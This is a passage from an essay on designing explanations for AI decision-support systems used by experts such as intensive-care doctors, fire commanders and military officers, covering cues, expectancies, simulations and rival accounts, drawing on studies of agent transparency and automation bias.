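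Some evidence also supports showing the AI's view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, now several generations old. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answers scored 82%, against 75% without AI. The three-point gap wasn't significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

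This may be partly because the AI's second opinion often repeated the doctor's own. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen them. Designers can avoid this by withholding the doctor's answers from the model until it has finished its analysis.

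Waiting too long to show a recommendation is also a risk. In about half of the decisions in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians gave their first answer before hearing any findings from the physical examination. The recommendations came at the end of each case, and in 103 of the 306 decisions that were due to receive a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared.

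The intensive-care doctor has about five minutes, so it would be sensible for her to enter her plan first, with a tap or two, and then see the cues straight away. A trauma leader who decides in seconds has no time to enter a plan and would probably do better with cues that appear as the findings come in.

### Routine or discretionary decisions

The clinicians on the six teams distinguished decisions that guidelines largely settle from those that depend on judgment. When they first suspect sepsis, they start fluids and antibiotics quickly, because they think delay does more harm than aggressive treatment. They doubted that AI information would change anything at that point. How much fluid to give after that, and when to start withdrawing treatments, varies from doctor to doctor, and one clinician called a specialised unit "an evidence-free zone".

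It makes sense to put most of the effort into discretionary decisions, where a doctor is more likely to be unsure and so has a reason to read a cue. A cue is still useful for routine decisions, but a single line confirming that the plan follows the guideline would be enough. Doctors said they felt more confident when the AI, the guideline and their own plan all agreed, and one suggested a tool for people who haven't memorised the guidelines.

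The AI may be least reliable where doctors most want its help. Some of the same researchers later tested the model on 6,928 past patients in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). They compared its recommendations with what the clinicians had done, using an estimated score based mainly on survival. Overall, the model's policy scored 2.97 points better than the clinicians' decisions. For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points worse, although the confidence interval (−4.21 to 1.83) included zero. The drop in performance compared with other patients was significant.

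Designers also can't assume that an expert will see a decision as discretionary. The researchers chose the four think-aloud cases for their complexity, yet many of the fellows found some of them straightforward. Several times, fellows dropped a plan after seeing that hardly any earlier clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. One fellow was about to stop fluids and give diuretics, which make the body shed fluid as urine, but remarked that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. Other clinicians' habits can make a doctor reconsider her plan, but they don't prove it wrong.

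### Risks that depend on the plan

Two of the seven interfaces let doctors compare plans directly. When a doctor selected a plan, the screen showed how often similar patients who had received it later died or needed vasopressors. It also marked any statistically significant difference from the other plans. If fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received the plan, the screen gave no prediction.

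Doctors who already had two or three plans in mind found this useful. Some chose the plan with the lower risk, and others felt free to follow their usual practice when the plans showed no difference. Several fellows said they preferred figures from identifiable patients, which one of them called "true data", to a bare recommendation.

These figures are easy to misread, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. In this invented example, they gave diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering:

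| | Given diuretics | Not given diuretics |
|---|---|---|
| Already recovering | 3 of 15 died (20%) | 4 of 20 died (20%) |
| Not yet recovering | 2 of 5 died (40%) | 24 of 60 died (40%) |
| All | 5 of 20 died (25%) | 28 of 80 died (35%) |

A screen that showed only the bottom row would suggest that diuretics save lives, when in this example they make no difference. Matching patients on how ill they are reduces the problem, but it can't account for differences that aren't in the record. At a minimum, the display should state how many patients each figure is based on and that their doctors chose the treatment.

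### When mentioning a plan steers the decision

An interface can influence a decision just by naming a plan. One intensive care patient was on two vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid. Every AI interface for his case mentioned diuretics, even if only as an option to select. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these interfaces, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

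The numbers are small, and by Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The doctors also gave differing accounts of how the AI had influenced them, so asking them may not reveal the effect.

An appendix to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes how one doctor decided on Richard's treatment. The doctor first intended to give no fluid and to stop the second vasopressor. The screen showed no prediction for that plan, because too few similar patients had received it, but it showed favorable predictions for diuretics. The doctor ended up giving diuretics and keeping both vasopressors, and remarked that this felt "bold". The first plan may have been just as good, despite the missing prediction.

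The later experiment gives firmer evidence, and Richard was also one of its six complex cases. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to see one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

Physicians without AI chose the recommended treatment in 8.0% of decisions, and those who saw the recommendation chose it in 26.8%. The increase did not differ significantly when the advice was poor. Options to consider had a similar effect. When they were poor, physicians chose one in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% without AI. When the AI wrongly warned against good plans, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it is exploratory,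 but the effects are large.

Steering didn't make the physicians' decisions worse overall. Those who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Had they always followed the recommendation, the rate would have been only 31.8%. Many used poor advice as a starting point and chose something close to it, often keeping the AI's fluid plan but changing the vasopressor. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.9% of decisions when shown options to consider and 42.9% when shown options to avoid. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate without AI.

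The experiment tested plans with almost no explanation attached, and ten of the physicians wrote that they needed to know which clinical features the AI had used. It doesn't show whether cues would have helped them tell good advice from poor, but it gives designers a reason to name a plan only when the AI recommends it, and never as an example or to fill out a menu.

### A worked display, and signs that it is failing

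Suppose the intensive-care doctor has entered her plan to give another half litre of fluid. The screen then shows three cues and, below them, the AI's recommendation to stop the fluids and raise the vasopressor. The numbers are again invented and are not a guide to treatment.

| Cue | Readings behind it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Each litre helps for less time | The rise in pressure lasted 90 minutes after the second litre and 40 after the third | Fluid alone won't hold his pressure |
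| He needs more oxygen to stay at 96% | Oxygen up from 2 to 6 litres a minute since 20:00, breathing up from 20 to 26 | Fluid may be collecting in his lungs |
| His urine has not picked up | 20, 15 and 15 ml in the last three hours, despite 3 litres of fluid | He may not be short of fluid |

The display doesn't list his low blood pressure, infection or total fluid separately, because she knows about them. The only plan it names is the one the AI recommends. Each cue comes with its readings, so she can disagree with the interpretation and still use the facts. She might know, for instance, that a nurse turned up the oxygen before moving him and hasn't turned it down since. The designer must also have checked that these readings affected the recommendation.

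Such a display probably fails most often by showing experts what they already know. A designer can test for this by asking doctors to name the important cues before they look at the display. If it shows 30 cues across ten patients and the doctors have already named 27 of them, only 10% of the cues are new. A familiar cue may still be worth showing if the AI interprets it differently, as with the pressure that rose and then fell back. Otherwise the designer should leave it out, because doctors who keep finding nothing new will stop reading.

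Another bad sign is a display that looks much the same for every patient. If "low blood pressure" heads the list for everyone in septic shock, the display is describing the disease rather than the individual patient. A display can also draw attention to the wrong thing, as one surgeon in Mastrianni and colleagues' study feared, or leave out something that isn't in the record. If doctors often reply "yes, but" and then mention the same missing sign, the designer can tell which row to add to the cue table.

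The most worrying sign is doctors moving towards the AI's plan as often when it is poor as when it is good. The cues are then making the advice more persuasive without helping doctors judge it. A designer can detect this only by testing the cues on cases where the AI is wrong.

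## Stating what should happen next and where the plan could fail

The cues on the intensive-care doctor's screen describe her patient only up to 22:00. If she follows the AI's advice to stop the fluids and raise the vasopressor, she will want to know quickly whether that was a mistake. An explanation can help by giving her an expectancy, a prediction she can use to test the AI's assessment of the patient. If fluid is harming the man's lungs, his need for oxygen should stop rising within about an hour of stopping the fluids.

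The explanation can also simulate the action step by step so that the doctor can test it. For example, the drip stops, the dose goes up, the drug runs through a thin tube into a vein in the patient's arm, his blood pressure rises, and his kidneys start to recover. As she pictures these steps, the doctor may realize that this kind of drug can damage the tissue in his arm if the vein leaks, and decide to use a larger vein.

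Even if the AI is right that the man has had enough fluid, its plan may still fail because of a problem at the vein. His blood pressure may also rise even if the AI is wrong, since a vasopressor tightens blood vessels in patients who need fluid too. A rise therefore wouldn't prove that the AI had read his condition correctly.

The doctor can't tell what to watch or when to worry from a confidence score such as "80% confident". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can be uncertain about the facts, the consequences of an action or its own reasoning. Even an accurate probability is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know which of these it describes.

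In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. These labels made no overall difference to accuracy. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Accuracy did improve with a fuller display that showed how the system had compared the vehicles and the predicted effect of route conditions on each one.

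### Two fires that didn't respond to water

Two incidents in Klein and colleagues' fireground study show how experts respond when an expectancy fails. In one, a captain led his crew into a house that had smoke but no visible fire. They saw occasional flames in a room beyond the living room and sprayed them. The captain then took over the hose, but the water had no effect on the heat. He had kept the ear flaps of his mask open, and he noticed how quiet it was. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out.

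His crew didn't know he had sent the nozzleman outside, so they shouted that the man was missing. The captain stayed to look for him. The main fire was in the basement, and when the floor of the next room collapsed, the captain escaped through a window.

The captain put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought that the mismatch was the cue, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together in a fire. Any one of the three signs could have had an innocent explanation. A quiet fire may be nearly out, for example, and a hot room may take a while to cool. But a fire in that room should not have been so hot, so quiet and so indifferent to water all at once. (The captain was describing a fire from ten years earlier, which is plenty of time for a story to improve.)

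The other incident took place at the factory with the spongy roof. The commander had aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and was waiting for it to turn white, which happens when water reaches the seat of a fire and becomes steam. When it hadn't turned white after about 30 seconds, he began to worry that he didn't know where the seat was. He concluded that the fire was burning further inside and sent firefighters up to open the roof. Elsewhere in the study, however, the time allowed is 30 to 60 seconds, and the longer account in the appendix doesn't mention white smoke. Instead, a captain on the roof discovers how big the fire is. The half-minute test is therefore a good illustration of how commanders think, but it shouldn't be relied on heavily as a record of what happened that night.

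At a burning apartment building, another officer also saw no white smoke and grew worried after several minutes. He had judged the fire's location correctly, but steel safety doors were blocking his crews' way to the third floor, and they had gone to fetch tools before telling him. A missing sign can mean either that the reading is wrong or that nobody has managed to carry out the plan yet.

### A format with four parts

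Klein and colleagues' description of the factory fire includes a sign to watch for and a deadline. The reader of an explanation also needs to know what it means if the sign doesn't appear, and what to do then. The first two rows below restate what the firefighters did, although the captain in the house never thought of it in these terms. The third row is invented, like all the figures about this patient, and is not a guide to treatment.

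| Situation | Sign | Deadline | What its absence means | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory fire | The smoke turns white | About 30 seconds after the water goes on | The water isn't reaching the seat of the fire | Look for the seat further inside |
| House fire | The room cools | The second burst of water | The main fire is somewhere else | Get everyone out |
| Septic shock | He needs no more than 6 litres of oxygen a minute | 23:00, an hour after the fluids stop | Something other than fluid may be harming his lungs | Check that the drip is off, examine his chest again and order an X-ray |

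The sign has to be something the expert can see, hear or measure herself, so that she and the AI can't disagree about whether it has appeared. The last column should begin with a quick check that someone has carried out the plan. Otherwise, the doctor may abandon a correct reading because a nurse was called away before stopping the drip.

Deciding on the response in advance is useful even when nobody can say what the missing sign means. The captain couldn't have filled in the fourth column while he was in the house. He still knew to leave, because leaving a house that turns out to be safe does much less harm than staying in one that is about to collapse.

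The system can also check whether an expectancy is met. At 23:00 the doctor may be with another patient, and an alert that this patient's oxygen has gone from 6 litres to 8 would bring her back. But an expectancy also influences what people notice. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) write in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, a review for the US Army, that a pilot's understanding of a situation generates expectations, which direct where the pilot looks next. A doctor who is watching the patient's oxygen may pay less attention to his heart rhythm. One or two expectancies per recommendation are probably enough, and the ordinary alarms should stay on.

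### How far a missing sign should lower belief

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the AI has read the patient correctly. If it has, his oxygen need will stop rising by 23:00 with probability 0.9. If it hasn't, this will happen with probability 0.2. At 23:00 his oxygen need is still rising. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the reading is right is now:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no sign}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.08}{0.24} = \frac{1}{3}$$

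Out of 100 patients like him, the AI reads 80 correctly, and the sign fails to appear in 8 of those. It misreads the other 20, and the sign fails to appear in 16 of them. The AI is therefore right about only 8 of the 24 patients without the sign. If the sign does appear, the chance that the reading is right rises from 0.8 to about 0.95. The doctor learns much more from the sign's absence than from its presence, which is typical when she starts out fairly sure of the reading.

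These probabilities will often be rough guesses, so it helps to check how much the doctor's decision depends on them. If the probability of the sign appearing in misread patients were 0.4 instead of 0.2, its absence would lower her belief to 0.4, and she would probably do the same thing. Her starting belief matters more. A doctor who begins at 0.95 will still be at about 0.7 after the sign fails to appear, and might reasonably carry on while she looks for a second sign.

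The calculation also shows why the deadline matters. Suppose she checks at 22:15, when the oxygen need would have stopped rising in only 40% of correctly read patients and 10% of misread ones. If it is still rising, her belief that the patient was read correctly falls only from 0.8 to 0.73. Without a deadline in the explanation, she has to guess when a continued rise should worry her. Waiting longer makes the test more reliable, but the patient may get worse in the meantime.

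A sign is also of little use if it would probably appear anyway. One of the opening cases in *Decision Making in Action*, edited by Klein and colleagues, is about a banker who woke with agonising pain in the left side of his jaw. An emergency physician suspected stress and prescribed a painkiller and a sedative. The pain began to subside two hours later, which was consistent with stress but equally consistent with the actual cause, a nerve disorder whose attacks come and go. Later, a dentist replaced two fillings. The attacks continued, which was much better evidence against a dental cause, and the dentist referred him on.

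If a sign appears in 90% of correctly read patients and 70% of misread ones, seeing it raises confidence in the reading only from 80% to 84%. The rise in blood pressure after a higher dose of vasopressor may well be such a sign. A designer choosing between possible expectancies should therefore ask experts how often each sign appears when the reading is wrong. This is easy to forget because the cue table records what happens when the reading is right.

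### Producing a simulation

Experts' mental simulations have gaps too. One commander in the fireground study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the metal support of a highway sign while two of his crew held on to her. He pictured attaching the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and saw that turning her over to fasten it would endanger both her and the crew. Another standard strap had the same problem. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which can be buckled from behind, and ordered it. This took less than a minute. But firefighters wear ladder belts over thick coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder just below.

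His simulation was good enough to rule out two bad plans, but it didn't include the size of the belt. An AI system's simulations also leave things out, and what they leave out depends on how the system produces them.

Some systems choose actions with a planner, a program that uses a model of the world to predict the likely results of each possible action. A designer can display the sequence the planner expects for the action it recommends and the situation it predicts after each step. Reward decomposition, which researchers have used with game-playing systems, instead splits the expected result into what the plan gains and loses, without showing the order of events. The planner's sequence is usually the simulation most closely tied to the recommendation, but it tends to show only one line of events, in which the opponent makes the expected reply, although the planner may have considered thousands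 of others. An agent that replans as it goes may also depart from the displayed sequence as soon as something changes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that showing people a plan is useful only if it matches what the agent will do once new results come in.

Another method is to run the plan many times in a simulator, varying the weather, the delays or the patient's response at random, and count where it fails. This shows the expert a range of outcomes instead of just one, but it can't show her the effect of anything missing from the simulator. Roth and colleagues describe a helicopter commander who was flying soldiers to a house to capture someone. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that hadn't been in the images he was shown before take-off, and the soldiers had no ladders. A simulator built from those images could have left the wall out of every run.

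More runs can't correct for differences between the simulator and the real house. If a plan succeeds in 63% of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and 100,000 runs would cut it to about a third of a point. That margin covers only random variation within the simulator. A display that reports "63.2%" could lead the commander to expect the same precision in the real house.

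A language model can also write a short narrative of how the plan might unfold. It can draw on knowledge that nobody put into the simulator, and might mention that houses like this one often have walls. This method is the easiest of these to build because it needs no simulator. But the narrative may have no connection to the calculation behind the recommendation, it gives no trustworthy frequencies, and it may skip the dull step where the plan would fail. One solution is to give the language model the planner's sequence or the simulator's results and have it describe only those. Its extra ideas could go in a separate list, labeled as things the simulation didn't consider.

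All of these methods can miss a failure that falls outside the plan's goal. At a fire in a paint-thinner factory, the fire chief cooled the storage tanks with water and then switched to foam. The fire was under control within 40 minutes, so a simulation of the fire alone would have shown the plan succeeding. Meanwhile, foam and flammable liquid were draining into the basement of the building next door. Nobody noticed until a routine gas reading during the clean-up, and the chief had to call crews back.

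### Finding the weak stage

In an invented example, an AI system recommends sending a supply convoy to a town on the far side of a river. The trucks must reach the river before dawn, engineers must put a bridge across it, and the convoy must then drive on to the town. The chance of success at each stage, assuming that the earlier stages have worked, is 0.95, 0.7 and 0.95. The overall chance is:

$$0.95 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 \approx 0.63$$

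The same plan in 1,000 simulated runs would look roughly like this:

| Stage | Chance of success | Runs that reach it | Runs that fail there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the river before dawn | 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Bridge the river | 0.70 | 950 | 285 |
| Drive on to the town | 0.95 | 665 | 33 |

A commander who sees only the 0.63 can only accept or reject the plan. The table shows that more than three-quarters of the failures happen at the bridge. Making the drive to the river certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 0.67, while improving the bridging stage from 0.7 to 0.85 would raise it to 0.77. That gives the commander a reason to change the plan, perhaps by sending a second team of engineers. A different plan with three stages at 0.86 each would have nearly the same overall chance but no obvious place to improve it. The plan-dependent risks in the sepsis study had the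 same limitation as the 0.63, since they gave each plan's final outcome without breaking it into stages.

The commander also needs to know the first sign that the weak stage is going wrong. Suppose that in most of the runs that fail at the bridge, the engineers haven't anchored its first section by 04:30. The display could show: "Most likely to fail at the bridge. First sign: first section not anchored by 04:30. If so, keep the trucks under the trees and don't start crossing." This warning has the same four parts as an expectancy, but it tests the plan. The bridge may be late even if the AI was right about the enemy, the river and the road.

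The 0.7 has to be the chance of bridging the river given that the trucks arrived on time. Multiplying two separate estimates would give the wrong answer if, for instance, the same fog that slows the trucks also hides the engineers. The stage most likely to fail also isn't always the one where failure does the most harm. A convoy that arrives late can turn around, but if the bridge is lost halfway through the crossing, trucks are stranded on both banks. If the harms differ that much, the display should show both stages.

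### What the experiments on agent transparency found

Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies of people controlling unmanned vehicles. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model with three levels of information about an AI agent: its goals and intentions, the reasons for its advice, and the outcomes it predicts if the person follows that advice. Researchers call this agent transparency. Several experiments also gave people information about the agent's uncertainty.

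Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed team of vehicles while an agent suggested a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. People performed better as transparency increased, without taking longer or reporting more work. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a base-defence task and added first the agent's reasoning and then the uncertainties in its plans. People again performed better, and their trust better matched the agent's performance, but they took longer to respond.

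The benefits of showing uncertainty are less clear. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies. Seeing an agent's reasoning generally helped people, but in some studies further information made them perform worse. In the only study that measured how well people understood the situation, reasons and predicted outcomes improved their understanding, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. The findings on trust conflict. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when people saw the uncertainty, whereas *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding it produced no further increase. Perhaps people can use a specific warning, such as "the bridge may be late", more easily than a general warning that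 the prediction is uncertain, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

More recent work gives less reason to think that a fuller display helps people catch bad advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two experiments with 73 and 88 novices, using a task like the one in the 2024 study and advice that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, the fuller display didn't improve accuracy. In the second, people with the fuller display accepted correct advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Letting people choose which display to see didn't help either. They opened the fuller one on about 41% of missions, and nearly a quarter of the people in the second experiment never opened it.

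The researchers then pooled six of their own experiments. On average, the fuller display made people more accurate, faster and more trusting. But accuracy rose only because people accepted correct advice more often, and they also became more inclined to agree with the system in general.

The way the errors appeared on the screen may partly explain this. When the system gave wrong advice, it had often left out a condition such as rain on a vehicle's route. The map showed the rain, but the fuller display's graph of the system's calculations did not. To catch the error, a person had to notice that something was missing from the graph, which is hard even for experts. A line reading "rain on route 2: not included" would have been easier to spot. A system that could print that line would presumably not have made the mistake, but a separate program could produce it by comparing the conditions on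 the map with those in the calculations.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or other novices. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators as they handled several simulated flight tasks while automation took over some of the work. But displays of the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. The study was about handing tasks back and forth, not recommending plans, so it doesn't show that experts would do badly with a projected outcome. It does suggest that extra information on the screen burdens busy experts. None of these experiments tested an expectancy with a deadline and a response, so the four-part format still rests on field research and arithmetic.

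### When a vivid simulation persuades

One objection to showing simulations is that a step-by-step story in which the plan works may make the doctor or commander more confident without making the plan any better. The pooled results above fit this concern, as do those of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that gave people AI advice in four forms. People responded correctly, by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall recommendation and 66.9% when they also saw written explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But the results were almost exactly what we would expect if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, and they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

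An invented example shows how more agreement can look like better judgment. An AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without a simulation, a commander accepts 80% of its correct advice and rejects 50% of its wrong advice. With one, he accepts 90% of the correct advice but rejects only 40% of the wrong:

| | Right decisions without the simulation | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 of 100 cases | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
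| AI right in 50 of 100 cases | 40 + 25 = 65 | 45 + 20 = 65 |

In the top row, the simulation seems to help even though the expert catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. That benefit disappears if the AI becomes less reliable, perhaps because the enemy has changed tactics. This is a bad tradeoff in a job where a few wrong decisions cause most of the harm.

The effect can be avoided. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes studies in which transparency helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But fluent writing seems to make the effect harder to avoid. In a neuroradiology study that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes, readers took GPT-4's detailed explanations as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendation was wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models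 write at least as fluently.

A designer can reduce the risk by giving the failure as much detail as the success. If the display describes trucks rolling into the town at 08:00, it should also describe the bridge coming under fire with twelve trucks across. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can go ahead. For the convoy, a quicker version would be to ask the commander which stage worries him most before he sees the simulation. If he says the drive to the river and the simulation shows the most risk at the bridge, he has something specific to investigate. These measures are plausible but need testing.

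Expectancies offer some protection even after a story has persuaded someone. A doctor who was convinced at 22:00 will still get an alert at 23:00 if the man's oxygen need is rising, and she will already have a response ready. This works only if people can still change course when the deadline arrives. The doctor can restart the fluids after an hour, with some harm to the man's kidneys. The commander can't bring trucks back over the bridge once it is gone, so his warning sign has to appear before the first truck starts to cross.

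## Setting out rival accounts of the situation

If the man's need for oxygen is still rising at 23:00, an hour after the fluids stopped, the doctor will want another explanation. The fluid he has already had may still be leaking into his lungs, or the infection itself may be inflaming them. Some of his signs fit both explanations, but neither accounts for everything.

When cues conflict like this, experts build a story that accounts for the evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, psychologists who studied how jurors reach verdicts, called this explanation-based reasoning. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe how a person uses the same data to build an explanation for each possible conclusion. Each explanation has to account for all the data, so the person adds an assumption wherever a fact contradicts the conclusion. A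 doctor who blames the infection, for example, has to explain why the crackles appeared only after the third litre. She might assume that nobody listened to the man's chest before then.

An AI system can likewise present its reading of a situation as one of several rival accounts, each with the evidence for and against it and the assumptions it depends on.

### A captain with two stories

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023), the captain had compared two stories, that the aircraft was an airliner and that it was a military plane preparing to attack. Each story conflicted with some of the data. He rejected the airliner story because its conflicts were harder to explain away.

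He needed help to judge how plausible each story was, and he would have learned nothing new from a display that merely reminded him that airliners exist. Klein and colleagues' model describes how people judge plausibility. They build the story as a chain of events and imagine each step to see whether the causes they know of would produce it. When a step doesn't follow, they feel a gap. They may try to fill it by looking for more information, doubting the data, making an assumption or adding to the story. If the story is wrong, they keep finding anomalies, and each repair takes more effort. The strain may eventually make them "snap back", losing faith in the story and becoming open to one they had dismissed.

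People sometimes realize too late that their account of a situation is wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. In Klein and colleagues' account, the pilot at the controls apparently believed that the aircraft could not stall, so he kept climbing. A stall warning sounded and then stopped, which he probably took as a good sign. It had stopped because the plane was flying too slowly for the warning to work. When another pilot correctly lowered the nose, the plane sped up and the warning came back. The pilots' understanding of the situation depended on the assumption that silence meant safety, and nothing in the cockpit alerted them to this.

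The model is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring strain. Klein developed it by reading 23 written accounts himself, choosing the more detailed and reliable ones from the 73 in his earlier study of explaining. He tried to imagine what each person knew at the time, but hindsight is hard to put aside. For a designer, the model is mainly useful for showing why the screen should display assumptions, since a person who has explained away five facts, one at a time, may not notice how many assumptions the story now needs.

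### What the navy built

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It produced a prototype decision support system, which Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*. (Their paper dates the shootdown to 1986, which is a mistake.)

The designers started from a 1993 analysis by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of how a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer make decisions. When these officers assessed a situation, 87% of their information exchanges involved feature matching, or comparing events with ones they had experienced before, and 12% involved building a story. When they chose what to do, they recognised 94% of their actions as tactics that the rules of engagement called for, and worked out the other 6% from general experience.

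Like the fire commanders, these officers usually knew what to do once they had assessed the situation. The 12% figure probably understates the importance of story building, because a crew is most likely to misjudge aircraft that fit no familiar pattern.

In earlier simulator tests, experienced officers had trouble with the existing equipment. They confused contacts with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. The researchers tested a version of the prototype with six modules to help with such problems.

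| Module | What it showed | How the officers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | A contact's speed, height, course and distance, and whether the system considered it a threat | Used it often and found it easy to read |
| Track history | A graph of the contact's movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Used it often and valued information that was hard to get from existing systems |
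| Response manager | Planned actions, and the distances at which each would work | Used it often, but wanted to be able to change the actions |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the system's assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Found it helpful when data conflicted and they had time to read |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares showing how well the contact's data fitted a known type | Disliked it and didn't use it as intended |
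| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts and the latest alert about each | Wanted more contacts and a more graphic layout |

The basis-for-assessment module is the closest of these to a set of rival accounts. An officer could look at the case for calling a contact a threat, and then at how well the same data supported another assessment. Officers could also use the assumptions behind an assessment to decide what to check. For example, if calling an aircraft a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, the commander could send a friendly aircraft to look.

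Eight expert teams tested the prototype in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two using only the existing equipment and two using the prototype as well. At set times the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the important contacts had become obvious. With the prototype, the teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time reporting basic sensor data to each other.

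These are good results from real experts, though from only eight teams. They don't show that listing evidence and assumptions helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to assess the modules separately. The officers spent more of their time looking at the summary, history and response modules, so the gains may have come mostly from not having to remember whether an aircraft was descending.

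The researchers dropped the unpopular comparison-to-norms module from the next version. This is surprising, since they had designed it to support feature matching, the officers' main way of assessing a contact. But the officers liked the history graph, which also supported feature matching, probably because it let them recognise the pattern themselves, while the squares only showed whether the data matched. The module's identification of a contact's radar type did seem useful, since the teams asked fewer questions about such signals when they had the prototype.

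### Evidence in place of a recommendation

The navy's prototype started with its own assessment and gave the evidence for and against it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes starting with the user's idea instead. It compares two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

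His main complaint is that ordinary explanations give only the reasons for the AI's answer and against the other answers, so a user who suspects that another answer is right gets no help in making the case for it. He calls his alternative evaluative AI. In his example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system shows her that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, and that its irregular shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

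Miller supports the idea with a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Those who fixed on one explanation did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is close to what Klein's fire commanders did, and it suggests that an expert needs one serious challenge to her reading more than a long list of possibilities. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) describes a similar approach in a tutoring system, which had trainees list several hypotheses and then the evidence for and against each.

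Le, Miller and colleagues tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) by asking 302 members of the public whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. The error score below is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability a person gave and the actual outcome.

| What people saw | Error score (lower is better) | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
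|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence on it | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
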